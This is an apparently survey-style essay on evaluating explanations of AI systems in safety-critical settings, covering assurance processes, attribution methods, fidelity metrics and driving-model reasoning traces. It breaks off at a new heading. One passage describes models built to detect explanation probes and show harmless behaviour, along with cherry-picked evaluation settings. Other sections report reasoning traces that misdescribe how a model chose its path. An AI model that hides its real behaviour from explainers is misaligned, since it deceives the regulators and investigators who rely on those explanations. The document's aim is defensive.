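# Evaluating explanations of AI systems in safety-critical settings: domain knowledge, risk management and the system lifecycle

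## Safety-critical systems and the explanations produced for them

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people. Examples include railway signalling, flight controls, infusion pumps and car brakes. Engineers have decades of practice in showing that such systems are safe enough to use, but developers have more recently begun building machine learning into them. Machine learning produces a program, called a model, by fitting it to examples instead of having an engineer write rules. Such models now read X-rays and detect pedestrians in camera images, but people usually cannot tell why a model behaves as it does by inspecting it. Researchers have therefore devised methods that produce explanations. An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why an AI system produced an output or how it behaves in general. Doctors use explanations to decide whether to accept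 a diagnosis, regulators to decide whether to approve a product, and investigators to work out why a car did not stop.

### The vocabulary of safety engineering

One safety-critical system reads retinal scans and recommends how soon a patient should see a specialist: urgently, semi-urgently, routinely, or not yet. Another detects pedestrians at a crossing so that a car can brake for them.

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm. For the retina system, one hazard is that a patient with a fast-moving disease is on the routine waiting list. For the car, one is that it approaches an occupied crossing at speed without detecting the person there. Injury could still be avoided in both cases if a clinician rereads the scan or a driver brakes. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so an error count alone is a poor measure of safety. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021)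 point out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that a car that reads a 40 mph sign as 30 has made a much less serious mistake than one that reads it as 70.

Engineers control risk by writing safety requirements and then carrying out verification and validation. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) takes its definitions of both from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. Verification is objective evidence that the system meets its specified requirements, and validation is objective evidence that it meets the needs of its intended use, which includes having chosen the right requirements. For example, a pedestrian detector passes verification if it is required to find 93% of the people in its test images and does so. It may still fail validation if the requirements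 don't cover people in wheelchairs.

Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave safely and as intended where people use it. A safety case documents the basis for this confidence in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it, and test results or analyses at the bottom.

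### Why machine learning strains the usual method

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the standard sequence for engineering a safety-critical system. Engineers identify hazards, assess the risks, develop ways to reduce them, specify safety requirements, build the system, verify and validate it, and then maintain and monitor it. They also document the whole process for certification. Specifying the requirements matters most, because the later checks need a written requirement to check against.

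The specification of a learned component is its training data, and the National Academies report concludes that it will always be incomplete, since nobody can collect an example of every camera image combined with every laser scan. For inputs the data doesn't cover, safety depends on the assumption that similar inputs will get suitably similar responses. Hawkins and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of requirements, as a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly want from the component and what they manage to write down. Nobody can state which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian in the way an engineer can state the maximum flow rate of an infusion pump. In medicine, developers often aim to match human performance instead, but Jia and colleagues note that this standard is not fixed, because clinicians differ from one another, vary from day to day, and may disagree about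 the best treatment.

The other difficulty is that the model is opaque. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it. A neural network is a very large array of fitted numbers that can't be traced this way, so verification has to rely on testing, and test data can contain the same accidental patterns as the training data. The National Academies report describes a classifier that distinguished bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. If the test photographs also show bears in snow, the classifier will still score well and the test won't reveal the fault.

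Explanations have a demanding role in the safety argument because they must partly make up for the lack of a written specification and of a program that people can read. The same report recommends that engineers be able to see which input variables or image regions drove a prediction, and that they also test whether swapping the background changes it. It finds that detecting learned shortcuts requires advances in both test design and explanation methods.

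### The lifecycle, stage by stage

AMLAS, the University of York process that Hawkins and colleagues describe, is a convenient way to show where this work happens. Developers follow its six stages while they build a learned component, and each stage adds a part of the safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of evidence across the whole process.

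The first stage, scoping, starts from the safety requirements of the whole system and determines which of them the learned component must meet. For the car, one might be that the component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away from it. Human behaviour also affects what a system must achieve, including how closely an independent clinician checks a screening system's output and the human tendency to go along with a machine, known as automation bias.

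In the second stage, engineers translate the requirement into measurable properties of a model. For example, the box drawn around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would contain the person, and the component must detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose. At this stage, AMLAS counts interpretability as a safety requirement only if someone can link it clearly to a safety outcome, so it is not enough that clinicians would like to see reasons.

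The third stage is data management. The team specifies what the data must cover, then assembles separate sets for development, the developers' own tests and verification. The developers never see the verification set. The number of combinations to cover grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 for a road-sign reader with 43 classes of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion. Some will be missing from the data, and the team has to argue why the gaps are tolerable.

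In the fourth stage, model learning, developers choose a type of model, train candidates and record their reasons. They may prefer a decision tree to a neural network for a prognosis problem because clinicians can follow a tree. They also weigh errors according to their type. In the retina example, the model put 13 urgent cases on the routine list, while one human specialist put 20 there.

In the fifth stage, verification, a separate team tries to make the model fail using the hidden data and, where mathematically possible, proves properties of it. Explanations are also tested at this stage. DeepMind's retina system produces a map of the tissue as an intermediate step towards a diagnosis, and the guidance suggests showing clinicians the maps without the diagnoses to see whether they can interpret them. This is a sensible check, but it can only show that clinicians can read the maps, not whether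 the diagnoses depended on the features they noticed.

In the last stage, deployment, engineers install the model in the real system, test it in realistic scenarios and monitor the assumptions behind it. If they verified a pedestrian detector only for daylight, the car must measure the light and hand control back to the driver at dusk. They repeat this stage for every update. They also return to earlier stages, for example to collect more images with bright sun if failures cluster in those images.

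AMLAS concentrates on models trained once on labelled examples. It covers the component and leaves the wider system to other standards. Hawkins and colleagues published this first version before trying it on their planned case studies. The six stages of AMLAS do not include accident investigation, but people want explanations at both ends of a system's full lifecycle, which runs from hazard analysis to investigation and change.

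### What the explanation methods return

Explanations of AI systems can take forms as different as an equation, a coloured image and a paragraph of text. Some describe a single output (local explanations) and others describe the model as a whole (global explanations).

The simplest case is a model that a person can read, such as a short decision tree, a linear formula or a list of rules. The model is itself the explanation, so the two cannot differ. However, Jia and colleagues warn that even a nominally readable model becomes too hard for people to understand when it has too many inputs, or inputs of very different kinds. All other explanations in this field are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method computes them for a model that nobody can read directly.

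One approach is to fit a readable model to a small neighbourhood of the unreadable one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known version, LIME. To explain a prediction, LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the original model on each copy, gives the copies closest to the original the most weight, and fits a simple formula to the results. In symbols, it picks

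$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\; L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the original model, *g* a candidate from a family *G* of simple models, π<sub>x</sub> the weighting by closeness to the input *x*, *L* the weighted mismatch between *f* and *g*, and Ω(*g*) a penalty for complexity. For a patient whom the model diagnoses with flu, the output might be a short list: sneezing and headache count towards flu, absence of fatigue counts against it. Ribeiro and colleagues are frank about where this breaks down. If the model bends sharply even close to the patient, no straight-line formula will match it. And if a model calls photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no list of image patches can express that.

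Feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to an output. The dominant family is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on an idea from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value. The original problem was how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the input features, and the winnings are the difference between this prediction and the average one. The score of feature *i* is

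$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The term in square brackets is how much the prediction shifts when feature *i* becomes known in addition to those in *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The formula thus averages the shift in the prediction when feature *i* is revealed, over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time.

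In an invented example, the average patient has a predicted risk of 10%. Knowing only this patient's age raises the prediction to 12%, knowing only her blood pressure raises it to 13%, and knowing both raises it to 17%. Age adds 2 percentage points if it is considered first and 4 if it is considered second, so its score is the average, 3. Blood pressure adds 3 or 5, so its score is 4. The scores sum to 7, the difference between 10% and 17%. Together, the two features add 2 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits those 2 points evenly between them.

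This additivity is much of SHAP's appeal. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only one satisfies a set of desirable properties. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists them as local accuracy (the scores sum to the prediction), missingness (an absent feature scores zero) and consistency (if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, its score does not fall). The proof applies to the exact values, which are usually impractical to compute because twenty features already form over a million groups. Practical versions approximate them, and the general-purpose ones assume that the features are statistically independent. When these versions fill in the features they treat as unknown, they can end up querying the model about impossible patients, such as one with a toddler's weight and a pensioner's blood pressure. *Explainable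 Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the limitation as an assumption that features contribute independently to predictions, which is not quite right because the formula can handle features that act jointly, as the earlier example shows.

A saliency map shows attribution as an image. The basic method takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, meaning how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly, and colours the image accordingly. Gradients can become small when the network's confidence is already very high, so a feature that mattered may appear faint. Integrated Gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient along a path from a blank baseline image to the real one. The resulting heat map shows where in the image the model was sensitive, but not what it identified there.

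A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have classed this patient as ready for discharge if the patient's breathing rate had been lower. A search procedure looks for the nearest input that gives a different output, where "nearest" depends on the distance measure chosen. Measuring distance as the total size of all changes tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features, which people find easier to use. Adversarial examples are produced with nearly the same mathematics, but they are meant to cause the model to make errors through changes that a person will not notice.

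Other methods explain a model's output by showing example cases. A prototype is a typical example that represents a group. For instance, a clinician might see the training patient whom the model treats as most similar to the present one. An influential example is a training case that strongly shaped the model. Developers can find one by deleting a case, retraining the model and seeing what changes, but this is impractical for large datasets, so they use mathematical approximations. An influential example need not be typical. A mislabelled scan can be highly influential because it resembles no other case, so influential examples are useful for finding errors in the data.

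None of these methods shows what causes what in the world. Padmanabhan and colleagues recall a risk model which learned that patients with asthma had fewer complications, because such patients usually receive aggressive care. A feature attribution would show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, which would be a correct description of the model. A structural causal model is a directed graph with equations that represents causes and effects and can predict the effect of an intervention. Here it would have arrows from asthma to complications, from asthma to intensive care, and from care to complications. To predict what happens if doctors withhold the care, which is what a doctor needs to know, one replaces the equation for care with a fixed value and recomputes the rest. But such a graph describes patients, and its builders must justify it from medical knowledge or experiment. It does not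 show whether the risk model computes anything similar.

The newest family is the reasoning trace, text in which a model states reasons for its output as part of producing it. Language models routinely generate such text. For example, a driving system built on one might mention a cyclist on the left when it decides to slow down. Traces are the easiest of these explanations to read. They are also the only ones the model writes itself, without a separate procedure to derive them from its computation. A trace's fluency is therefore not evidence of its fidelity, which is how accurately it describes what the model computes.

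### Transparency, interpretability, explainability

Authors use the terms transparency, interpretability and explainability inconsistently, and those who define them do so differently. Padmanabhan and colleagues apply transparency to a model's internals, training data and measured performance, interpretability to its overall logic, and explainability to the rationale for an individual prediction. Jia and colleagues follow a US Food and Drug Administration workshop in making explainability one component of transparency, and treat interpretability as a necessary facet of explainability. In *Interpretability requirements*, a guidance page from the York programme behind AMLAS, Ward instead makes interpretability the broader term and treats transparency and post-hoc explanation as types of it.

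A developer can publish where the training data came from, use a model simple enough to follow, or compute an account of an opaque model's output, and can do any one of these without the others. "Explainability" in a standard or a sales brochure could mean any of the three, so it is worth finding out which of them the reader will get.

### Who wants an explanation, and when

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, classify the demand for explanations by who wants them, when and why. They distinguish eight groups: people affected by a prediction, end users such as drivers, expert users such as clinicians, regulators, service providers, accident investigators, lawyers and courts, and insurers. These groups may want an explanation for clarity, compliance with rules, confidence in a prediction, consent and control, challenging a decision, or continual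 improvement. The explanation may come before, alongside or after the prediction. McDermid and colleagues focus on people outside the development team, so the first row of the table below comes from Ward and the other rows from McDermid and colleagues.

| Who | When | What for | What the explanation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Throughout development | Predicting and correcting faults | Mostly the whole model |
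| Regulator | Before deployment | Confidence, compliance | The whole model and its data |
| Service provider | Before deployment | Confidence, compliance, improvement | The whole model and its data |
| Expert user | With the prediction | Confidence, control, challenge | The single prediction, and the model behind it |
| End user | With the prediction | Consent, control, challenge | The single prediction |
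| Person affected | With the prediction, or later in a dispute | Challenge | The single prediction |
| Accident investigator | After the incident | Clarity, compliance, improvement | The single prediction and the whole model |

A regulator needs to know how the model behaves across a population rather than for one patient, so McDermid and colleagues suggest readable models, adversarial examples and influential training cases. A clinician must decide about one person now, and may get more from a counterfactual, particularly when she has information the model was not given, such as a biopsy result. They doubt that explanations in the moment would be useful to drivers at all, and they would accept a more powerful, less readable model in a car if investigators could still analyse it after a crash. They therefore disagree with researchers who hold that only readable models should be used for critical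 decisions.

The scheme rests on the York group's experience of working with developers, industry and regulators. The group did not survey the people in the table, and it calls for empirical work to confirm the scheme. Its other main point, which does not depend on a survey, is that explanation methods describe a model's behaviour without justifying it. For example, a method can show that a model gives great weight to age, but not whether it should, because the weight reflects what improved accuracy in training. The people who chose the data and the target are accountable for that weight.

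A heat map on a retinal scan might help a consultant notice that the system had relied on a smudge, but it could be nearly useless to the regulator who approved the system a year earlier or to the investigator who asks a year later why a patient lost her sight. There is therefore little point in asking whether the heat map is a good explanation without specifying who will use it, for which decision and at which stage of the system's lifecycle.

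## Fidelity: whether the explanation describes what the model did

People use explanations for different decisions, nearly all of which require the explanation to be true of the model. Suppose a heat map shows a clinician that a diagnosis rested on a lesion, but the model responded to a surgeon's pen mark beside it. She will accept the diagnosis on the wrong grounds, and a developer using the same map will look for the fault in the wrong place. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) includes both kinds of use among its reasons for requiring fidelity, which it calls faithfulness and defines as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input.

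Fidelity measures how well an explanation matches the model, while accuracy measures how well the model's outputs match the world. For the classifier that distinguished bears from dogs by the snow behind them, a heat map that highlights the snow has high fidelity even though the model is bad. A high fidelity score is therefore no reason to believe the model's output. A heat map that highlights the bear's face would be more plausible, because it agrees with what people think should matter, but it would misrepresent how the model made its decision.

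Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input, the explanation method's settings or the trained model change slightly. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the version that concerns the input with a quantity they call max-sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{SENS}(\Phi,f,x,r)=\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\;\|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\|$$

One computes the explanation Φ for every input *y* within a small distance *r* of the real input *x* and reports the largest difference from the explanation for *x*. In practice, evaluators sample these inputs at random.

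An explanation can be unstable even when the model is stable. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) give the example of a function that stays at zero until its input passes 100 and then starts to rise. A gradient-based explanation gives the input no importance at 99.9 and full importance at 100.1, although the output has barely changed. On a bedside monitor, such an explanation would keep changing while the patient's condition and the risk score stayed the same. But stability alone is worth little, because the most stable explanation is one that never changes, such as the same heat map for every patient, which Yeh and colleagues point out is vacuous. They recommend improving stability only when this does not reduce fidelity. In most of their experiments, averaging an explanation over slightly altered inputs improved both.

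### Removing inputs and watching the output

The most common tests of fidelity assume that removing a feature that mattered to the model should change its output. In the deletion test for heat maps, the evaluator ranks the pixels by their scores in the map and replaces the top few with a neutral filler, such as black or grey, which researchers call a baseline. She runs the model on the altered image, records its score for the original class, and repeats this with the next-ranked pixels until the whole image is filler. The faster the score falls, the better the heat map does. The insertion test starts from an image of pure filler and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a fast rise is good.

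A similar pair of tests applies to explanations that select a few words or features without scoring them. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the evaluator removes the selected features, and it should be high. Sufficiency is the drop when the evaluator keeps only those features, and it should be low.

All four tests check whether the explanation has picked out or ranked the right features, but they don't check whether the size of each score is right. Yeh and colleagues' infidelity measure does:

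$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi,f,x)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi-[\,f(x)-f(x-I)\,]\big)^{2}\Big]$$

Here *I* is a change that the evaluator makes to the input, such as setting one feature to its baseline. The term *I*<sup>⊤</sup>φ is the drop in output that the attribution scores φ predict for that change, and the term in square brackets is the actual drop. The evaluator squares the difference between them and averages over the changes she chose to try, so a perfect score is zero.

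### An alarm that needs two conditions

In a hypothetical chemical plant, an alarm fires only if the pressure is high and the relief valve is shut. The input *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1 if the pressure is high and 0 otherwise, and *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1 if the valve is shut and 0 otherwise. At the baseline, both inputs are 0. The alarm computes *f* = *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>. Both conditions hold now, so the output is 1.

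To find the SHAP scores, reveal the conditions one at a time. Whichever comes first adds 0, because one condition alone doesn't trigger the alarm, and whichever comes second adds 1. Averaged over the two orders, each condition scores 0.5. There are three possible removals to compare with these scores:

| What is removed | Drop the scores predict | Drop observed | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
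| High pressure | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Shut valve | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With equal weight on each removal, the infidelity is 0.5 divided by 3, or about 0.17.

An operator who sees "pressure 0.5, valve 0.5" will conclude that each condition accounts for half of the alarm. Opening the valve would stop the alarm, but she may think it would remove only half the reason for it. A more dangerous mistake is likely if the pressure sensor fails and reads zero. The alarm then cannot fire, but she may expect the valve reading to give a weaker warning.

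The scores don't contain the information she needs. SHAP also gives each condition a score of 0.5 for an alarm that fires when either condition holds, and for a gauge that displays the average of the two. Removing one condition lowers the output by 1 in the original alarm, by 0 in the either-condition alarm, and by 0.5 in the gauge. The scores predict the drop correctly only for the gauge.

No other pair of scores would fix the problem. If the three removals are weighted equally, infidelity is lowest when each condition scores two-thirds, but this still leaves an error of 0.11, and the scores add up to more than the alarm's whole output. Yeh and colleagues prove that Shapley values minimise infidelity under one particular weighting, which puts unlimited weight on removing everything at once and so forces the scores to add up to the total. SHAP has therefore calculated its scores correctly,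 but they are accurate only for the two conditions together, and operators usually deal with one at a time. It would be more useful here to give the operator a counterfactual explanation, that the alarm would have stayed silent if the valve had been open.

### Randomised models and planted causes

Other tests alter the model instead of the input. Everything a neural network has learned is in its weights, so an explanation that stays the same when the weights are scrambled cannot be describing what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues compute heat maps for a trained network, replace its weights with random numbers, compute the maps again and compare. They randomise all the weights at once, progressively through the layers, or in a single layer only. For a linear model *f* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>,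 the gradient explanation is the pair of weights, so it changes when they do and passes the test. They also shuffle the labels in the training data, train a second network on the shuffled data, and check whether its maps differ from the first network's.

Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produce maps that are independent of the model's parameters and training data, despite good results on other metrics, according to the technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). However, the result can depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures that contain more than one object, with one network trained to predict a shape and another to predict a digit in the same picture. Guided Backpropagation passed these tests. Its maps highlighted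 the object that determined the label and looked different from the maps of a random network. Failing on one set of images is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing is also only weak evidence that a method describes what the model did, because a map can depend on the weights and still misdescribe what they do.

The image tasks with two objects work partly because the evaluator knows where the answer should be. In planted-cause tests, the evaluator goes further and builds a model with a known mechanism, runs the explanation method on it and checks whether the method finds that mechanism. Lee and colleagues provide a set of such tests, which they compare to the unit tests that programmers write for individual functions. They construct most of the networks by hand because a network trained on data may learn a different rule from the one the evaluator intended.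 If the explanation then didn't match the intended rule, the error could be in either the explanation method or the model.

Each test isolates one kind of behaviour, such as the AND rule of the plant alarm or the either-condition rule. One test covers features that cancel each other. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose normal temperature would ordinarily lower the predicted risk, but who has just taken a drug to reduce fever. Another test covers zeros that carry meaning. A heart rate of 0 is very informative, but a method that treats 0 as "nothing there" may give it no importance. The tests can also reveal programming errors, and Lee and colleagues report that the tests exposed an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library.

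These models are far smaller and simpler than a network that reads scans, so passing the tests doesn't establish that a method is faithful in a hospital. Failing them is more informative, because a method that misses a planted AND rule in a toy network can't be relied on to find one in a large network. The "correct" score is also partly a convention. As the alarm example shows, no pair of numbers can describe the effect of every removal under an AND rule, so whoever writes the test has to choose which numbers count as right.

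### Why the scores disagree

Nobody has a list of a trained network's true reasons to compare an explanation with. In their position paper *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) regard this missing ground truth as the central difficulty in evaluating explanations. Researchers therefore measure properties that a good explanation ought to have. Seth and Sankarapu sort most of these metrics into six families: faithfulness, robustness, localisation (whether the explanation highlights the relevant region), complexity, randomisation, and conformity to mathematical axioms. The boundaries between the families are unclear. They describe randomisation metrics partly as a check that explanations stay stable under small perturbations, whereas Adebayo and colleagues' test requires explanations to change.

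Seth and Sankarapu argue for a core of standard metrics that are hard to manipulate, and for benchmarks in particular fields such as healthcare and finance. They also say existing metrics neglect systems that combine text and images, which matters for a medical model that reads a scan and a referral letter together. They report no new experiments, so the strength of their case depends on whether existing metrics are as unreliable as they claim. There is now good evidence that this is true of the deletion and insertion tests.

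In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) varied only the filler that replaces removed pixels in the deletion test. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images with ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using fillers such as black, the image's average colour, blurred or shuffled patches, and random noise. The ranking of the methods changed with the filler, so someone can choose a filler that favours a particular method. The rankings were similarly unstable for a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

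They also prove that this happens in a linear model. If the filler is zero, removing feature *i* changes the output by its weight times its value, *w*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>, so the best explanation for the deletion test ranks features by this product, as Integrated Gradients does. If the evaluator instead adds random noise to the feature, the change depends on the weight alone, and the plain gradient is best. Both explanations describe the same formula correctly. Integrated Gradients shows what each feature contributed to the output, while the gradient shows how strongly the output would respond to a change in the feature.

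The insertion test gave more consistent rankings across 11 fillers and 14,000 explanations, but Picard and colleagues found a reason that makes this less reassuring. The test starts from an image of pure filler, unlike anything the network saw in training, and 80% of the final score accumulates while the image is still far from normal. A heat map therefore scores well mostly by making a meaningless image recognisable quickly. In the deletion test, 80% of the score accumulates while the image is still fairly normal for the network.

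Removing information and keeping the image realistic are conflicting aims, and none of the existing fillers that Picard and colleagues tested achieved both. With most fillers, the network confidently predicted a class even when the image contained nothing but filler. They propose designing a filler for each network, an image that activates as few of the network's high-level features as possible, and report a better trade-off. Their experiments, in a manuscript dated June 2024, used ordinary photographs, so the size of the effect on X-rays or lidar data remains to be measured. The mechanism should carry over, since a black square is no more natural on a chest X-ray than on an ordinary photograph.

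Explanation methods also disagree with one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of the field, cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four benchmarks. The median rank correlation between methods widely treated as interchangeable was below 0.5, where 1 means they rank the features identically. The taxonomy also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet a short list of reasonable requirements at once. These include a form of fidelity and the requirement that the scores add up to the total change in output.

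Gradients and SHAP values are different quantities, so a disagreement between them does not necessarily mean that one method is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output number and divide the input into features in the same way, then comparing how they fill in missing features. A remaining difference is evidence about the methods' quality only if all three match.

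Shanklin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the fidelity metrics. They prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. They attribute this to the definition of fidelity rather than to measurement error. "Accurately represents the model" does not specify which comparisons to make, what counts as a favourable response from the model, or how to combine the results, and each metric makes these choices differently.

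The two scores can differ widely, as the plant alarm shows. Suppose the explanation is just "because the pressure is high". Removing the high pressure silences the alarm, so the explanation gets the best possible score for comprehensiveness. But keeping only the high pressure does not trigger the alarm, so it gets the worst possible score for sufficiency. The explanation is useful to an operator looking for any way to remove the cause of the alarm, but not to an investigator who needs the full set of conditions that produced it.

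Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators must justify a metric by what the explanation is for. They apply this to the lists of reasons that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, using one bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons. The legal setting supports some of the choices in that procedure and leaves others open. This approach seems right for safety-critical systems too, but it gives evaluators more to report. A statement that an explanation method "has high fidelity" means little unless they also name the metric, the filler and the decision that the explanation is supposed to inform.

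### Manipulated explanations and manipulated scores

Someone who wants a model to look better than it is can tamper with the explanations or with their evaluation. Seth and Sankarapu cite 2020 work by Slack and colleagues on attacks that distort post-hoc explanations. LIME and SHAP are vulnerable because they feed the model altered, often impossible inputs. A developer could add a component that recognises these inputs and switches to harmless behaviour. The explanation would then describe that harmless behaviour instead of how the model treats real patients or drivers. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the switch, because they use real inputs.

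Tampering with the evaluation takes less skill. The developer can try several fillers, sample sizes or metrics and report the combination that gives the best score. Seth and Sankarapu add that researchers can optimise an explanation for a metric without making it truer, and that much of this can happen unintentionally when they pick convenient settings. A regulator could sensibly fix the metric and its settings before seeing any results, and have somebody other than the developer run the test. This would not stop a model that recognises artificial inputs from behaving differently on them. An evaluator who suspects this can compare the model's behaviour on altered inputs that look realistic with its behaviour on those that don't.

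### Reasoning traces in driving models

A feature attribution has high fidelity if its scores match how the output responds to the inputs. Fidelity is more complicated for a reasoning trace, because the model generates the text as well as the action. Suppose a vision-language-action model for driving, which takes in camera images and produces both text and a planned path, outputs "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down" and then plans a slower path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that people infer from such a sentence both that the stated reason contributed to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian was a relevant cause of the slowing. Either can be false while the other is true.

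A trace may also improve driving without describing how the model chose the path. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves driving and faithful if it describes how the model chose the path. In their example of faithful reasoning, a car changes lanes and the trace cites a fallen tree. If the tree was the reason, the car should stay in its lane when someone removes the tree from the image.

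In *Lost in Fog*, the largest of the recent driving experiments, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) degraded the camera images instead of editing traces or removing objects. They ran Alpamayo R1, a driving model from NVIDIA, on 1,996 recorded scenarios, first with clean images and then under eight kinds of degradation, including fog, darkness and sensor noise. For each of the 15,968 degraded runs, they checked whether the explanation had changed by even one word and how far the planned path had moved. The path moved by an average of 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same and 21.8 metres when it changed.

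Priyadershi and Frtunikj define deviation as the length of the difference between two whole trajectories of 64 points each, so 21.8 metres corresponds to about 2.7 metres per point if every point differs equally, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. The average error against the car's actual route rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres under the heaviest noise. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between changed explanations and deviation across eight averages, one for each kind of degradation, but the correlation across individual runs was 0.53.

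The result suggests that a changed explanation could serve as a warning. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treated each change as an alarm and counted a deviation of more than 5 metres as unsafe. The alarm detected 65% of the unsafe cases, and 83% of its warnings were correct. In heavy noise, it was also triggered in 27% of the safe cases. The method cannot yet be used as a monitor on the road, because a car there has no clean image to compare with the foggy one. The text alone was not a warning either, since it described the lane ahead as clear in equally confident language for corrupted and clean images.

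The experiment is weak evidence of fidelity. Fog could disturb the text and the path separately, without the text influencing the path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who work at NVIDIA, say that the link is correlational. They also found that the model's path error was 11.8% lower on average when it generated an explanation than when they cut the text off after one token. This suggests that the reasoning helps the model predict the path, but the extra computation could also have reduced the error, whatever the text said.

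Manalu and colleagues ran the more direct test. They kept the images fixed, edited the model's own trace and measured how far the path moved. One edit deleted the trace, and another reversed its decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right". A model might react to any change of wording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For scale, they compared each result with the effect of blanking out the cameras. They also checked whether the unedited paths ended on the side the trace stated. The percentages below are calculated from their average displacements.

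| Model and dataset | Effect of deleting the trace | Effect of reversing the decision | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | about 0% | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | about 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

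AutoVLA's traces predict well which way the car will go. But deleting the text moved the path more than twice as far as reversing its meaning did, so the stated decision seems to have played only a small part in producing the path. A passenger could use these traces to anticipate a turn, but an investigator could not cite them as its cause. Reversing the stated decision had a clearer effect on the Alpamayo models' paths, but in normal operation the stated side predicted the car's direction only about as well as chance.

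Some of the Alpamayo mismatches may come from the measure. Manalu and colleagues judge direction by the side on which the path ends, but the Alpamayo traces include small nudges around obstacles, and a path that nudges left on a road that bends right could still end on the right. This seems unlikely to explain all 84 contradictions among Alpamayo-1.5's 155 cases, so the result still qualifies *Lost in Fog*. A change in Alpamayo-R1's trace may be a good sign that something has disturbed the model, even if the trace describes the path poorly.

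The models did better on the other half of the test, whether the text follows the scene. Manalu and colleagues took the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and removed it from the images along with its shadows and reflections. The new traces consistently stopped mentioning the object, but the new path did not always match the new text.

Training may make models' explanations more faithful. Foutter and colleagues first compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded better driving, using 200 samples. The paths often improved even where an annotator judged that the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a second model, Pinocchio, to score whether the scene description, justification, chosen manoeuvre and path agree, and used its scores as a reward. They report that this improved faithfulness by 4% and 18% compared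 with two other training approaches, and that the resulting model responded 1.6 times as much as an existing model to unusual altered scenes.

Foutter and colleagues prove that this kind of agreement is necessary for fidelity but not sufficient. A model could compute its path in some other way and still generate a perfectly consistent explanation. Rewarding consistency could in principle make such explanations more polished. The results on altered scenes are better evidence than the consistency scores because they show the behaviour changing with the stated cause.

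### Reasoning traces in clinical language models

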